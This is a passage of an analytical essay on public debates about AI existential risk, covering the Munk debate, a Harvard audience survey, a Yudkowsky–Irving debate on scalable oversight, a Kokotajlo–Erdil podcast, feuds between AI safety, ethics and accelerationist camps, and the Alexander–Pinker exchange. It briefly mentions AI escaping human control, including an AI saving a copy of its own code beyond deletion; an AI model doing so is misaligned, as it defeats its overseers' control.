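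The scoring also affects which arguments help a speaker win. Suppose 100 listeners will each vote for the motion if they think the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. One argument against the motion takes 60 of them from 90% to 60%, and another takes five of them from 52% to 48%. The first lowers the average estimate by 18 points but wins no votes, while the second lowers it by only 0.2 points but wins five. A speaker who wants to win should use the second and avoid concessions that might sway listeners near 50%.

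### Where the speakers talked past each other

The motion gave no date, no probability and no assumption about what people would do to prevent a disaster. Each speaker could therefore defend a different claim.

LeCun said that people would make AI safe, while Bengio and Tegmark said that people had to recognise the threat to deal with it. These positions are compatible, because both follow from the view that advanced AI will be dangerous unless engineers do a lot of difficult work. The two sides disagree about whether engineers will do it. In interviews that The Hub, a Canadian news site, recorded before the debate, LeCun compared the task to making jet engines safe. He said that if AI could not be made safe, "we're just not going to build it", and gave nuclear-powered cars as an example of a technology abandoned as too dangerous.

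Tegmark thought companies were already failing this test. He said that thinkers had warned for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to code, and that commercial pressure had led companies to do both. The question of whether companies would give up a profitable but unsafe system is much narrower than the motion, and there is some historical evidence on it. It looks like a crux for LeCun, because his confidence depends partly on developers being willing to stop.

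The speakers also had different timelines in mind. By von Wendt's account, Bengio thought superhuman AI possible within 5 to 20 years, while Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. The motion gave no date, so both could be right about it if the danger arrives in 2100. Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, which is a reason to discuss something else but isn't evidence about whether the threat exists.

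Von Wendt reports that Tegmark put the risk above 10%, and that LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. These estimates differ by a factor of at least ten million. Mitchell declined to give a number. A listener who put the risk at 2% had no obvious way to vote, because that is well below Tegmark's figure and far above LeCun's.

Dividing the speakers into teams hid some of their differences. A vote against the motion counted for both LeCun and Mitchell, but they disagreed about superhuman AI. LeCun thought it was possible in the foreseeable future, though important parts were missing, and Mitchell did not. LeCun's safety plan was unnecessary for now if Mitchell was right, and much of her reassurance failed if she was wrong. Gans thought that Bengio and Mitchell, who were on opposite teams, agreed more than they realised, and that their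 remaining disagreement was between optimism and pessimism, with no solid evidence to settle it.

Von Wendt suspects that the contrast with Mitchell helped LeCun, who may have seemed moderate beside her. Mitchell called Bengio and Tegmark's concerns "ungrounded speculations", while they remained polite throughout. Her remark was blunt criticism of a claim and doesn't meet the earlier definition of incivility, but von Wendt found it arrogant. He thought it had hurt her reputation, while a commenter thought her confidence had helped it. Von Wendt calls himself "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark, and one email vote can't separate the effect of Mitchell's tone from that of her arguments.

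The written discussion afterwards corrected at least one misunderstanding. Von Wendt had listed Bengio's estimate of the risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. Another commenter had moved towards Bengio's position, partly because LeCun and Mitchell made only points the commenter already knew and accepted. The same commenter found Tegmark's arguments poor and said von Wendt's post made LessWrong look like an echo chamber.

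The interviews before the debate came closer to finding cruxes than much of the debate itself. Rudyard Griffiths, who also moderated the debate, asked LeCun which opposing argument he found most credible. LeCun named the problem of designing AI to be safe. He said that language models like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up could produce human-level intelligence, which he doubted. He had an alternative design in mind but had not built it, "so we don't know if it works". He also predicted that these models would disappear within five years, which observers can check in mid-2028.

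When Griffiths asked what LeCun would need to see to become concerned, LeCun didn't name anything. He talked instead about why his old friend Geoffrey Hinton had become worried and why he disagreed with him. Still, Griffiths had no side to defend, and LeCun could admit that his design was untested without an opponent there to respond.

### A book talk at Harvard

Matching people's answers before and after an event solves one of the problems with the Munk vote. Kestin and Soares (2026) did this at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, by then president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, who raised objections he had collected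 from academics and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

In the survey, audience members estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They answered anonymously by choosing one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

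The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The median could only move in steps of 20 points, which can make a small shift look large. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

People who said they already knew the subject well changed less.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
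|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The rank correlation between familiarity and the change in people's estimates was −0.38, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed, so the tendency is clear but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The fall among experts comes from two people, too few to show anything about experts in general.

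Random changes can't easily explain the overall rise. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least 29 out of 35 going up would be about 1 in 17,000. But the event had no control group, so this calculation can't show what caused the rise. Soares's arguments, his manner, or the reactions of other people in the room may have caused it. Some people may also have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing an invited speaker, even on an anonymous form.

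Another problem is that forty people left early and answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share of people who raised their estimates falls from 33% to 22%, and the mean increase falls to about 4 points. The mean still rises under this assumption, but some of the missing people may have become less worried.

The audience was also unusual before Soares began. Kestin and Soares note that AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023, a tenth of the audience's starting figure. Part of the gap arises because that question didn't assume that companies proceed unimpeded, and because AI advanced a lot in between. But people who choose to attend a talk about a book with this title probably also respond to the talk differently from sceptical AI researchers.

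Kestin moderated the conversation with Soares and did not defend a rival position, though they both call it two-sided. Soares spoke alone for the first 13 minutes, and Kestin's task included drawing out Soares's arguments as well as questioning them. Kestin did raise real objections. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better.

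This may be why the Harvard audience moved more clearly than the Munk audience. Readers of the 2021 takeoff exchange also moved towards Yudkowsky, who had made more of the arguments. At the Munk Debate, both sides had equal time for their set speeches, and the vote barely changed. These events differed in too many ways to settle the matter. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally skilled sceptic give the opening talk, with the other as the questioner. If people moved towards whoever spoke first and longest, the movement would be poor evidence about whose case was better.

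The link with familiarity has a similar weakness, because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several persuasive new arguments might conclude that they had known little beforehand. Changing their minds would then have led them to report low familiarity, rather than low familiarity making them more likely to change their minds. Asking the question before the event would have avoided this problem.

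If the link is real, the most likely explanation is that people who knew the subject had already taken most of the arguments into account. They might also have been more attached to their views. An argument that experts have never heard should shift their views if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

Kestin and Soares treat people's greater confidence as further evidence that they updated their beliefs. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had known little beforehand. But hearing one side of a dispute argued well can also make people more confident, whether or not that side is right. Kestin moderated the event and Soares was the main speaker, so it would help if someone uninvolved repeated the survey. It would also help to survey people again a month later, because the second survey came immediately after the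 event and nobody knows whether the change lasted even a week.

### Yudkowsky and Irving at ILIAD III

In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. Irving had worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute before becoming chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that Irving says is pursuing a portfolio of approaches to making superintelligence safe. Much of the debate was about scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't reliably check alone.

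One such method has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* traces its research on this method partly to a paper by Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei. Irving, who was one of the debaters at the conference, therefore had a professional interest in whether a judge can learn the truth by watching two sides argue.

Yudkowsky began by joking that he and his opponent would resolve all their disagreements within the hour. He then suggested a quick survey before they discussed anything in depth. They would take turns stating beliefs they suspected the other might reject, and the listener would show how much he disagreed by the height of his hand, from near the floor for very little to high in the air for a lot.

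Yudkowsky first stated that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not achieve "superalignment", or aligning AI far more capable than people. Irving signalled high disagreement. To produce *Transcript*, the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) merged the output of five transcription services, spent about six hours correcting it, and then had to add such signals by hand.

The speakers found a major disagreement within about 80 seconds. In 2021, by comparison, Ngo and Yudkowsky talked for more than a week before discovering that they meant different things by "miracle". The survey also made each speaker think about what the other believed, since he had to guess where they would differ. A speaker trying to win votes would have more reason to choose the statement his opponent would find hardest to answer.

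However, a raised hand doesn't show why someone disagrees. Yudkowsky's statement combined claims about how difficult the problem is and how capable institutions are, so Irving could have thought that the problem was easier, that institutions were more capable, or both. A raised hand also doesn't show whether two people are using a word differently, as happened with "miracle".

Another limit of the survey is that hand height shows only how far apart people are on a narrower question. As with Mara and Tom, that question matters more if its answer would move them a long way on the main one. Suppose two people are 70 points apart on a question whose answer would move each of them by only 10 points on whether AI will go well. That question accounts for 7 points of their disagreement on the main question (0.7 × 0.1). A question on which they are 30 points apart, but whose answer would move each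 of them by 70, accounts for 21 (0.3 × 0.7). Debaters who pursue whatever gets the highest hand may therefore choose the wrong topic. They could avoid this by adding a second signal for how far the answer would move them on the main question.

Yudkowsky and Irving then discussed how Resolution's work might reduce the danger, before examining scalable oversight in depth. Oversight was a sensible topic given their first disagreement, because ordinary institutions have a better chance of aligning systems smarter than people if people can supervise them. Overseeing such systems is also one of the hard problems that Hubinger says has not yet arrived. Yudkowsky might still think that oversight works in principle but that institutions would botch it, so the first disagreement could remain even if the two agreed completely about the method.

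### Kokotajlo and Erdil on a podcast

Dwarkesh Patel expected a debate when he invited Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil onto his podcast in November 2026. Kokotajlo co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and has also written an article with sceptics of that view. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that the two guests "ended up agreeing on a lot more than I expected".

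The main disagreement was over an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses every human expert. According to Patel's summary, Kokotajlo put the probability of this happening before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

Erdil attributed the gap to how much each of them believed in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems keep improving AI by making more efficient use of a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. The feedback loop lasts long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify high confidence in the scenario.

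Kokotajlo expected AI companies to automate AI research completely, slightly more likely than not in 2027. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would soon disappear. Someone could reject his conclusion by expecting automation to take longer or to accelerate progress less. Erdil's explanation concerns the acceleration, so evidence that AI was doing most AI research might not change his mind much unless progress also sped up.

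Patel reports that both men thought their probabilities did not differ hugely. That view is reasonable for deciding whether to prepare, since even a 20% chance of such an upheaval justifies a serious plan. They agreed that society needed such a plan, and that antagonising China was unwise if a global treaty might be necessary. Their agreement didn't settle what the plan should be, and Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development.

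The difference is large enough to help compare the two views. If Kokotajlo's probability is 50% and Erdil's is 20%, an intelligence explosion before 2029 would shift the odds towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 2.5. If it doesn't happen, the odds would shift towards Erdil's by a factor of 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5). The factors for the Olympiad bet were 2 and about 1.1, so observers would learn more from this forecast either way.

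But the two men would need to agree on terms first. In the conversation, Erdil gave the feedback loop a 10–20% chance "over the next three years", which runs almost to the end of 2029. Patel's summary covers only the period before 2029, and it is about AI that surpasses all human experts. A slower process could produce such AI without the loop, and observers would then disagree about who had been right.

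The conversation closed with predictions for 2027, which are easier to check. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expected AI that could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots for simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. If AI can do these things by then, it would do little to show which of them was right, because someone who expects superintelligence should expect those abilities too. If it can't, that would count against both men's views, but more heavily against Kokotajlo's.

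A second crux was how well powerful AI systems would treat people, and whether it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. The debaters had no probabilities to compare on this question. The niceness of current systems is evidence only to the extent that it would persist in far more powerful ones, which has not been tested. The same problem divides researchers over how hard alignment is.

Patel also wrongly introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, and the format let Kokotajlo correct him at once. Kokotajlo said people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless they slowed the companies down substantially. An opponent trying to win over an audience would have had a reason to keep attacking the stronger claim. Patel had no such reason and could accept the correction, though a host who knows less than the guests may also miss errors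 that an opponent would catch.

It is harder to tell whether the conversation produced the agreement or only revealed it. Patel chose the guests, and Kokotajlo had already shown that he could find common ground with sceptics. Patel's surprise shows that his picture of the dispute changed, but it is little evidence of whether either guest's did. The hand signals from ILIAD III would help if speakers repeated them at the end. A hand that dropped from high to low would show that something had changed during the conversation, while two hands that were low from the start would show that the host had misjudged the disagreement.

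## Hostility between the AI safety, AI ethics and pro-acceleration camps

Kokotajlo and Erdil could compare probabilities because each assumed the other meant what he said. In the wider argument over AI, many people instead attribute their opponents' claims to money, ideology or ambition, and often stop discussing the claims themselves.

### The three camps

People in the AI safety camp worry most about losing control of systems more capable than humans. Their best-known public text is a single sentence from May 2023 calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and more than 350 others had signed it.

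People in the AI ethics camp study harms that automated systems already cause. In a 2023 Scientific American article, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna listed such harms as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that when a system fails, safety researchers often look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the goal served and which historical inequalities the system reproduces.

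The pro-acceleration camp thinks delay does the most harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history, and blames people who slow it down for the deaths it could have prevented. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, warns that small companies can't afford to follow safety rules. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide to the camps published by eNCA, notes that accelerationists also make their fortunes from the technology.

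### The 2023 letter and its critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces a passage in which they asked whether humanity should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they had good reason to think the risks were manageable.

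The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with it. They asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

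The critics of the AI pause letter also agreed with some of it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them supporting watermarks that help distinguish real from synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas. The critics and the letter's supporters both wanted more outside control over companies, so they could have written a short joint list of measures while still disagreeing about the risk of extinction.

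Ethicists who replied to the "AI Pause" letter also attacked the outlook behind it. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* reports that they called longtermism a dangerous ideology. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This was a strong objection, because nobody can enforce a pause without defining what it covers. She also said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor. The donation may be a reason to read the letter carefully, but arguing about Musk would not define the pause.

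### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the ideological criticism further and coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern enhancing people, settling space and creating superhuman minds. Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, and effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the acronym dates from when Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics.

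In the paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They accuse the movement's members of using talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

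They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety tests, instead of one system meant to do everything. Someone who rejects the historical link with eugenics could still accept the engineering argument that nobody knows how to test a system with no defined purpose. Many safety researchers have a similar worry.

The writer Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepting that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For example, Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, both expect it to shape the future more than almost any other technology. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

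Torres asks what longtermists would refuse to do if they thought it would secure a future paradise. Brennan answers that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists acting on their most extreme thought experiments. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, did commit an enormous fraud, which Brennan says effective altruists universally condemned. The kind of reasoning Torres worries about may still have contributed to the fraud, but one case is weak evidence about a whole movement.

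Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, and some arithmetic supports this. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 80 million, without counting anyone not yet born. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight, and only the value of future people could make the risk a priority. Longtermism is therefore central to the dispute if the risk is tiny, but much less important if it is a few per cent.

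Brennan also reads Torres uncharitably at times. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines, while conceding that Torres may have meant something milder. Torres has faced far worse than uncharitable reading, including death threats and harassment. Brennan condemns these and argues, fairly, that a movement isn't responsible for everyone who does this. Threats can still drive critics out of a debate, though, even if almost everyone on the other side disapproves.

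### Do the two fields work together?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select those on either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers stayed within one of the two groups.

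The figure probably exaggerates the divide, because the authors' labels come from the same papers as the links between them. An author counts as "pure safety" if their papers match only safety keywords, and as "pure ethics" if they match only ethics keywords. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them "mixed", so the two pure groups can never be directly linked. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the labels or the links, but that doesn't remove the problem. They also classed 51% of the 4,564 authors as mixed, but a single keyword from the other list was enough for that label.

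The divide between the fields has less effect on longer chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But with random labels these authors still lie on 53% of the shortest paths, so much of this fragility comes from the general shape of the network.

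Even a perfect measure of separation wouldn't show that hostility caused it. Researchers mostly write with people in their own department or company, and the two fields have different methods, conferences and funders. Two fields with no history of conflict might be just as separate, but the study doesn't include such a comparison. Separation may also cause hostility, since it is easier to think badly of people you have never worked with. A better test would check whether joint papers between the two fields became rarer after the 2023 dispute, relative to joint papers between two other fields. It would still miss people who use each other's research without writing together, a limitation Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

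### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

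Coxon said his warning was not a "marketing stunt", but many people suspected it was. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes their theory that alarm about AI excites investors and leads to regulation, which the leading companies can shape so that new competitors can't afford to enter. Musk called the affair a "psy op", though he owns a competing AI company and had signed the 2023 letter.

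Musk was responding to the researcher Parker Thayer, who had described a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". As evidence, Thayer said that people worried about extinction had spread Coxon's posts within minutes, and that many of these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. He pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two major funders of AI safety work, had invested in Anthropic. According to Ough, the two men would say they invested to help steer a more responsible company.

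These accusations don't fit together well. Regulating AI into oblivion would make an investment in Anthropic worthless, and a ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies along with their rivals. Quick support from people who already agreed with Coxon is also to be expected, whether or not anyone planned it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more careful accusation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon belonged to an organised network before joining either company and timed his announcement with its support, but he also calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt". A sincere person can take part in a publicity campaign, so evidence of planning doesn't show that Coxon was lying.

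Senior figures in the Trump administration soon joined in, attacking effective altruism within a week, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Gold described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026). Trump's allies also tried to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). Some critics told Fortune's Emily Forlini that these attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI (*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026).

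Effective altruists also faced accusations from opposite political directions. In October, Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that they had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of charities, advocacy groups and political committees. That same month, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Both writers oppose the movement. Its members may have different motives, and neither accusation is evidence of whether advanced AI is dangerous.

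Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, wrote of "cult-like beliefs", but also objected to treating forecasts that AGI or superintelligence is close as settled fact, and that objection doesn't depend on the insult. SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on such a forecast. The argument is weaker where Maréchal describes AGI or superintelligence as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, since an AI could escape human control without being any of those things.

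Safety advocates responded with a similar accusation. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted posts by dozens of critical accounts into nine "lines of attack". All nine surged after Coxon resigned. Johnston, a safety advocate, concludes that the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry had largely driven the backlash. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote concern about AI risk, and that some of the critics had no known ties to industry.

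Johnston's evidence has much the same weakness as Thayer's. Sincere critics would also post more after a resignation that made headlines, so the surge doesn't show coordination. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the criticism, so the sample can't show how common industry ties are among critics in general. One of the nine "attacks" is the argument that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation, which is an ordinary policy position.

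Both sides spend money on politics. eNCA reports that Andreessen and his allies give large sums to political committees that support AI growth, and that Anthropic leads an effort to match them. This spending is a good reason to be sceptical of both sides' advertising, but it isn't evidence of which side is right about the technology.

### What podcast guests disagreed about

The Lex Fridman podcast study mentioned earlier helps show what people would still disagree about if everyone were sincere. Koçak and colleagues had two language models analyse the guests' statements separately and a third combine the results. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. In 82% of pairs from different speakers, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers did the same for debates about jobs and AI companionship, and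 the table shows those results alongside the figures for existential risk.

| What the two sides disagreed about | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The remaining disagreements were over definitions. Speakers' premises about existential risk involved values fairly often, but speakers disagreed about values less than that would suggest. The central causal dispute was whether an AI's makers design its behaviour, and can therefore control it, or whether that behaviour emerges in ways they can't foresee. Optimists argued, for example, that designed systems would lack the drives that evolution gave animals, while pessimists expected a misaligned superintelligence to pursue goals that left no room for people.

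Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values. The models may have missed some conflicts, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues said in an earlier abstract that the debates about existential risk and jobs involved no significant disagreement on moral values. The newer figures support the weaker conclusion that values were seldom the main source of conflict.

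The result applies less to the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers, because the study only compared conclusions about the same topic. Someone who thinks extinction gets too much attention and wrongful arrests too little is disagreeing about which topic matters more, and this method would largely miss that kind of disagreement. The complaint is partly about values and partly about whether concern for one problem takes money and attention from the other. Researchers could measure the second part.

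Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, so their study can't show that anyone is sincere. They warn that disputes now based on forecasts and causes may become conflicts over identity and values. The attacks on effective altruism look like a step in that direction, since people who reject a forecast because of the group that made it may also reject the evidence for it.

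### When motives are relevant

Motives matter most when people have to take someone's word for something. Outsiders can't see how carefully Anthropic works, so Coxon's resignation is evidence about it, and how strong that evidence is depends partly on him. Suppose a researcher with no earlier worries has a 20% chance of quitting with a public warning if the company is careless, and a 2% chance if it is careful. The warning then multiplies the odds of carelessness by ten. If someone who already feared the worst would quit 30% of the time at a careless company and 20% at a careful one, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. An observer who started at 50% should move to 91% in the first case and 60% in the second. (These figures are invented.)

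Goertzel's claim about Coxon's past, if true, is therefore relevant. It also affects how much weight to give colleagues who agreed with Coxon, since members of a close-knit group aren't fully independent witnesses. The same reasoning applies to an industry employee who says everything is under control.

Coxon's motives matter much less when readers can check the argument themselves. If someone argues that an AI can save a copy of its own code where nobody can delete it, engineers can test that claim no matter who funded it. Funding can still distort a whole body of research even when everyone is honest, because funders choose which questions people study. The remedy is to look for the questions that went unstudied, since the funding doesn't make the existing studies wrong.

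If no behaviour could count against an accusation about motives, the accusation has replaced the argument. For example, critics who treat a company's warnings as hype and its silence as a cover-up have stopped using evidence. People may also have an incentive to make such accusations, as with the insults discussed earlier.

The useful part of an accusation is often its claim about effects. "They want regulation to crush their rivals" is hard to prove, but people can check whether a particular rule would crush them. A safety audit costing $5 million would take half of a startup's $10 million annual budget, but only 0.05% of a larger company's $10 billion budget. Lawmakers could exempt small developers or pay for their audits without deciding whether anyone at Anthropic was sincere.

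## The exchange between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker in 2026

In September 2026, during the backlash that Johnston documented, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker of smearing people who fear AI instead of answering them. Pinker replied with an open letter, Alexander answered it, and Pinker then wrote an essay that takes most of an hour to read. They argued about how Pinker had behaved and whether AI could become far more intelligent than people. They had already disagreed about AI in 2022, so readers can compare what each said then with what AI has done since.

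### The 2022 exchange

In June 2022, Alexander was debating Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, about whether bigger versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 would stop making silly mistakes. Pinker was discussing the same question by email with them and others, and wrote an essay about it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, published the essay on his blog with his own response and Pinker's reply (*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson 2022).

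Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers would build "better and better gadgets" but no all-powerful superintelligence.

The exchange was friendly, and Pinker joined it without being provoked. Aaronson also noticed that Marcus and Alexander, who had proposed bets about what AI would do by 2030, differed much less in their probabilities than in their rhetoric.

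### The challenge and the refusal

On 20 September 2026, Alexander told Pinker on X that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position in public against someone who would push back. Alexander offered to meet him anywhere. In another post that day, he listed attacks that he said Pinker had made or helped to spread, including claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room.

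Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, compared the challenge to a duel and declined it. He objected that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward zingers, bring out the psychology of dominance and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which he says began with Malcolm Gladwell calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he says observers agreed the debate was not edifying.

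The Munk Debate supports some of these objections, since its yes-or-no vote did not cover most of what the speakers disagreed about. But the objections apply better to contests than to live conversation in general. Kokotajlo and Erdil had no vote to win on Patel's podcast, and Alexander and Pinker could have tried a similar conversation.

Alexander had wanted to bet money on the debate. Pinker replied that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not whether someone persuades an audience. The bets that Alexander and Marcus discussed in 2022 were closer to the kind Pinker wanted.

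In his reply of 6 October, Alexander agreed that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because he found Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and California law forbade a duel. He wrote that it would satisfy him to read Pinker's words back to him on stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

The serious argument behind the joke is that a famous author can dismiss a group for years and choose which of its replies to answer, while an opponent on stage can insist on a response. But Alexander did much of this in writing. He quoted Pinker's statements about AI from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and Pinker used "Really? Really?" as the heading of the first part of his next essay.

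Because the exchange was in writing, readers could also check what both men remembered. Pinker said in September that he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander. But in the 2022 essay he had asked whether Alexander was right about bigger models and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". The disagreement was mild but public, and an audience in a hall could not easily have looked it up.

### Attacking ideas and attacking people

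Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, such as one in which an AI turns people's bodies into paperclips. He added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, and that Alexander was taking his criticism personally.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle how to judge remarks about a group. In 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quoted Pinker as saying that people worried about extinction from AI shared a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He said they started with a few assumptions and kept adding dubious ones, and that these communities had "jumped the shark". Readers can check the complaint about assumptions against the arguments, but "jumped the shark" is only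 mockery. Alexander identifies with the people Pinker was describing, so he could reasonably feel insulted even though Pinker hadn't named him.

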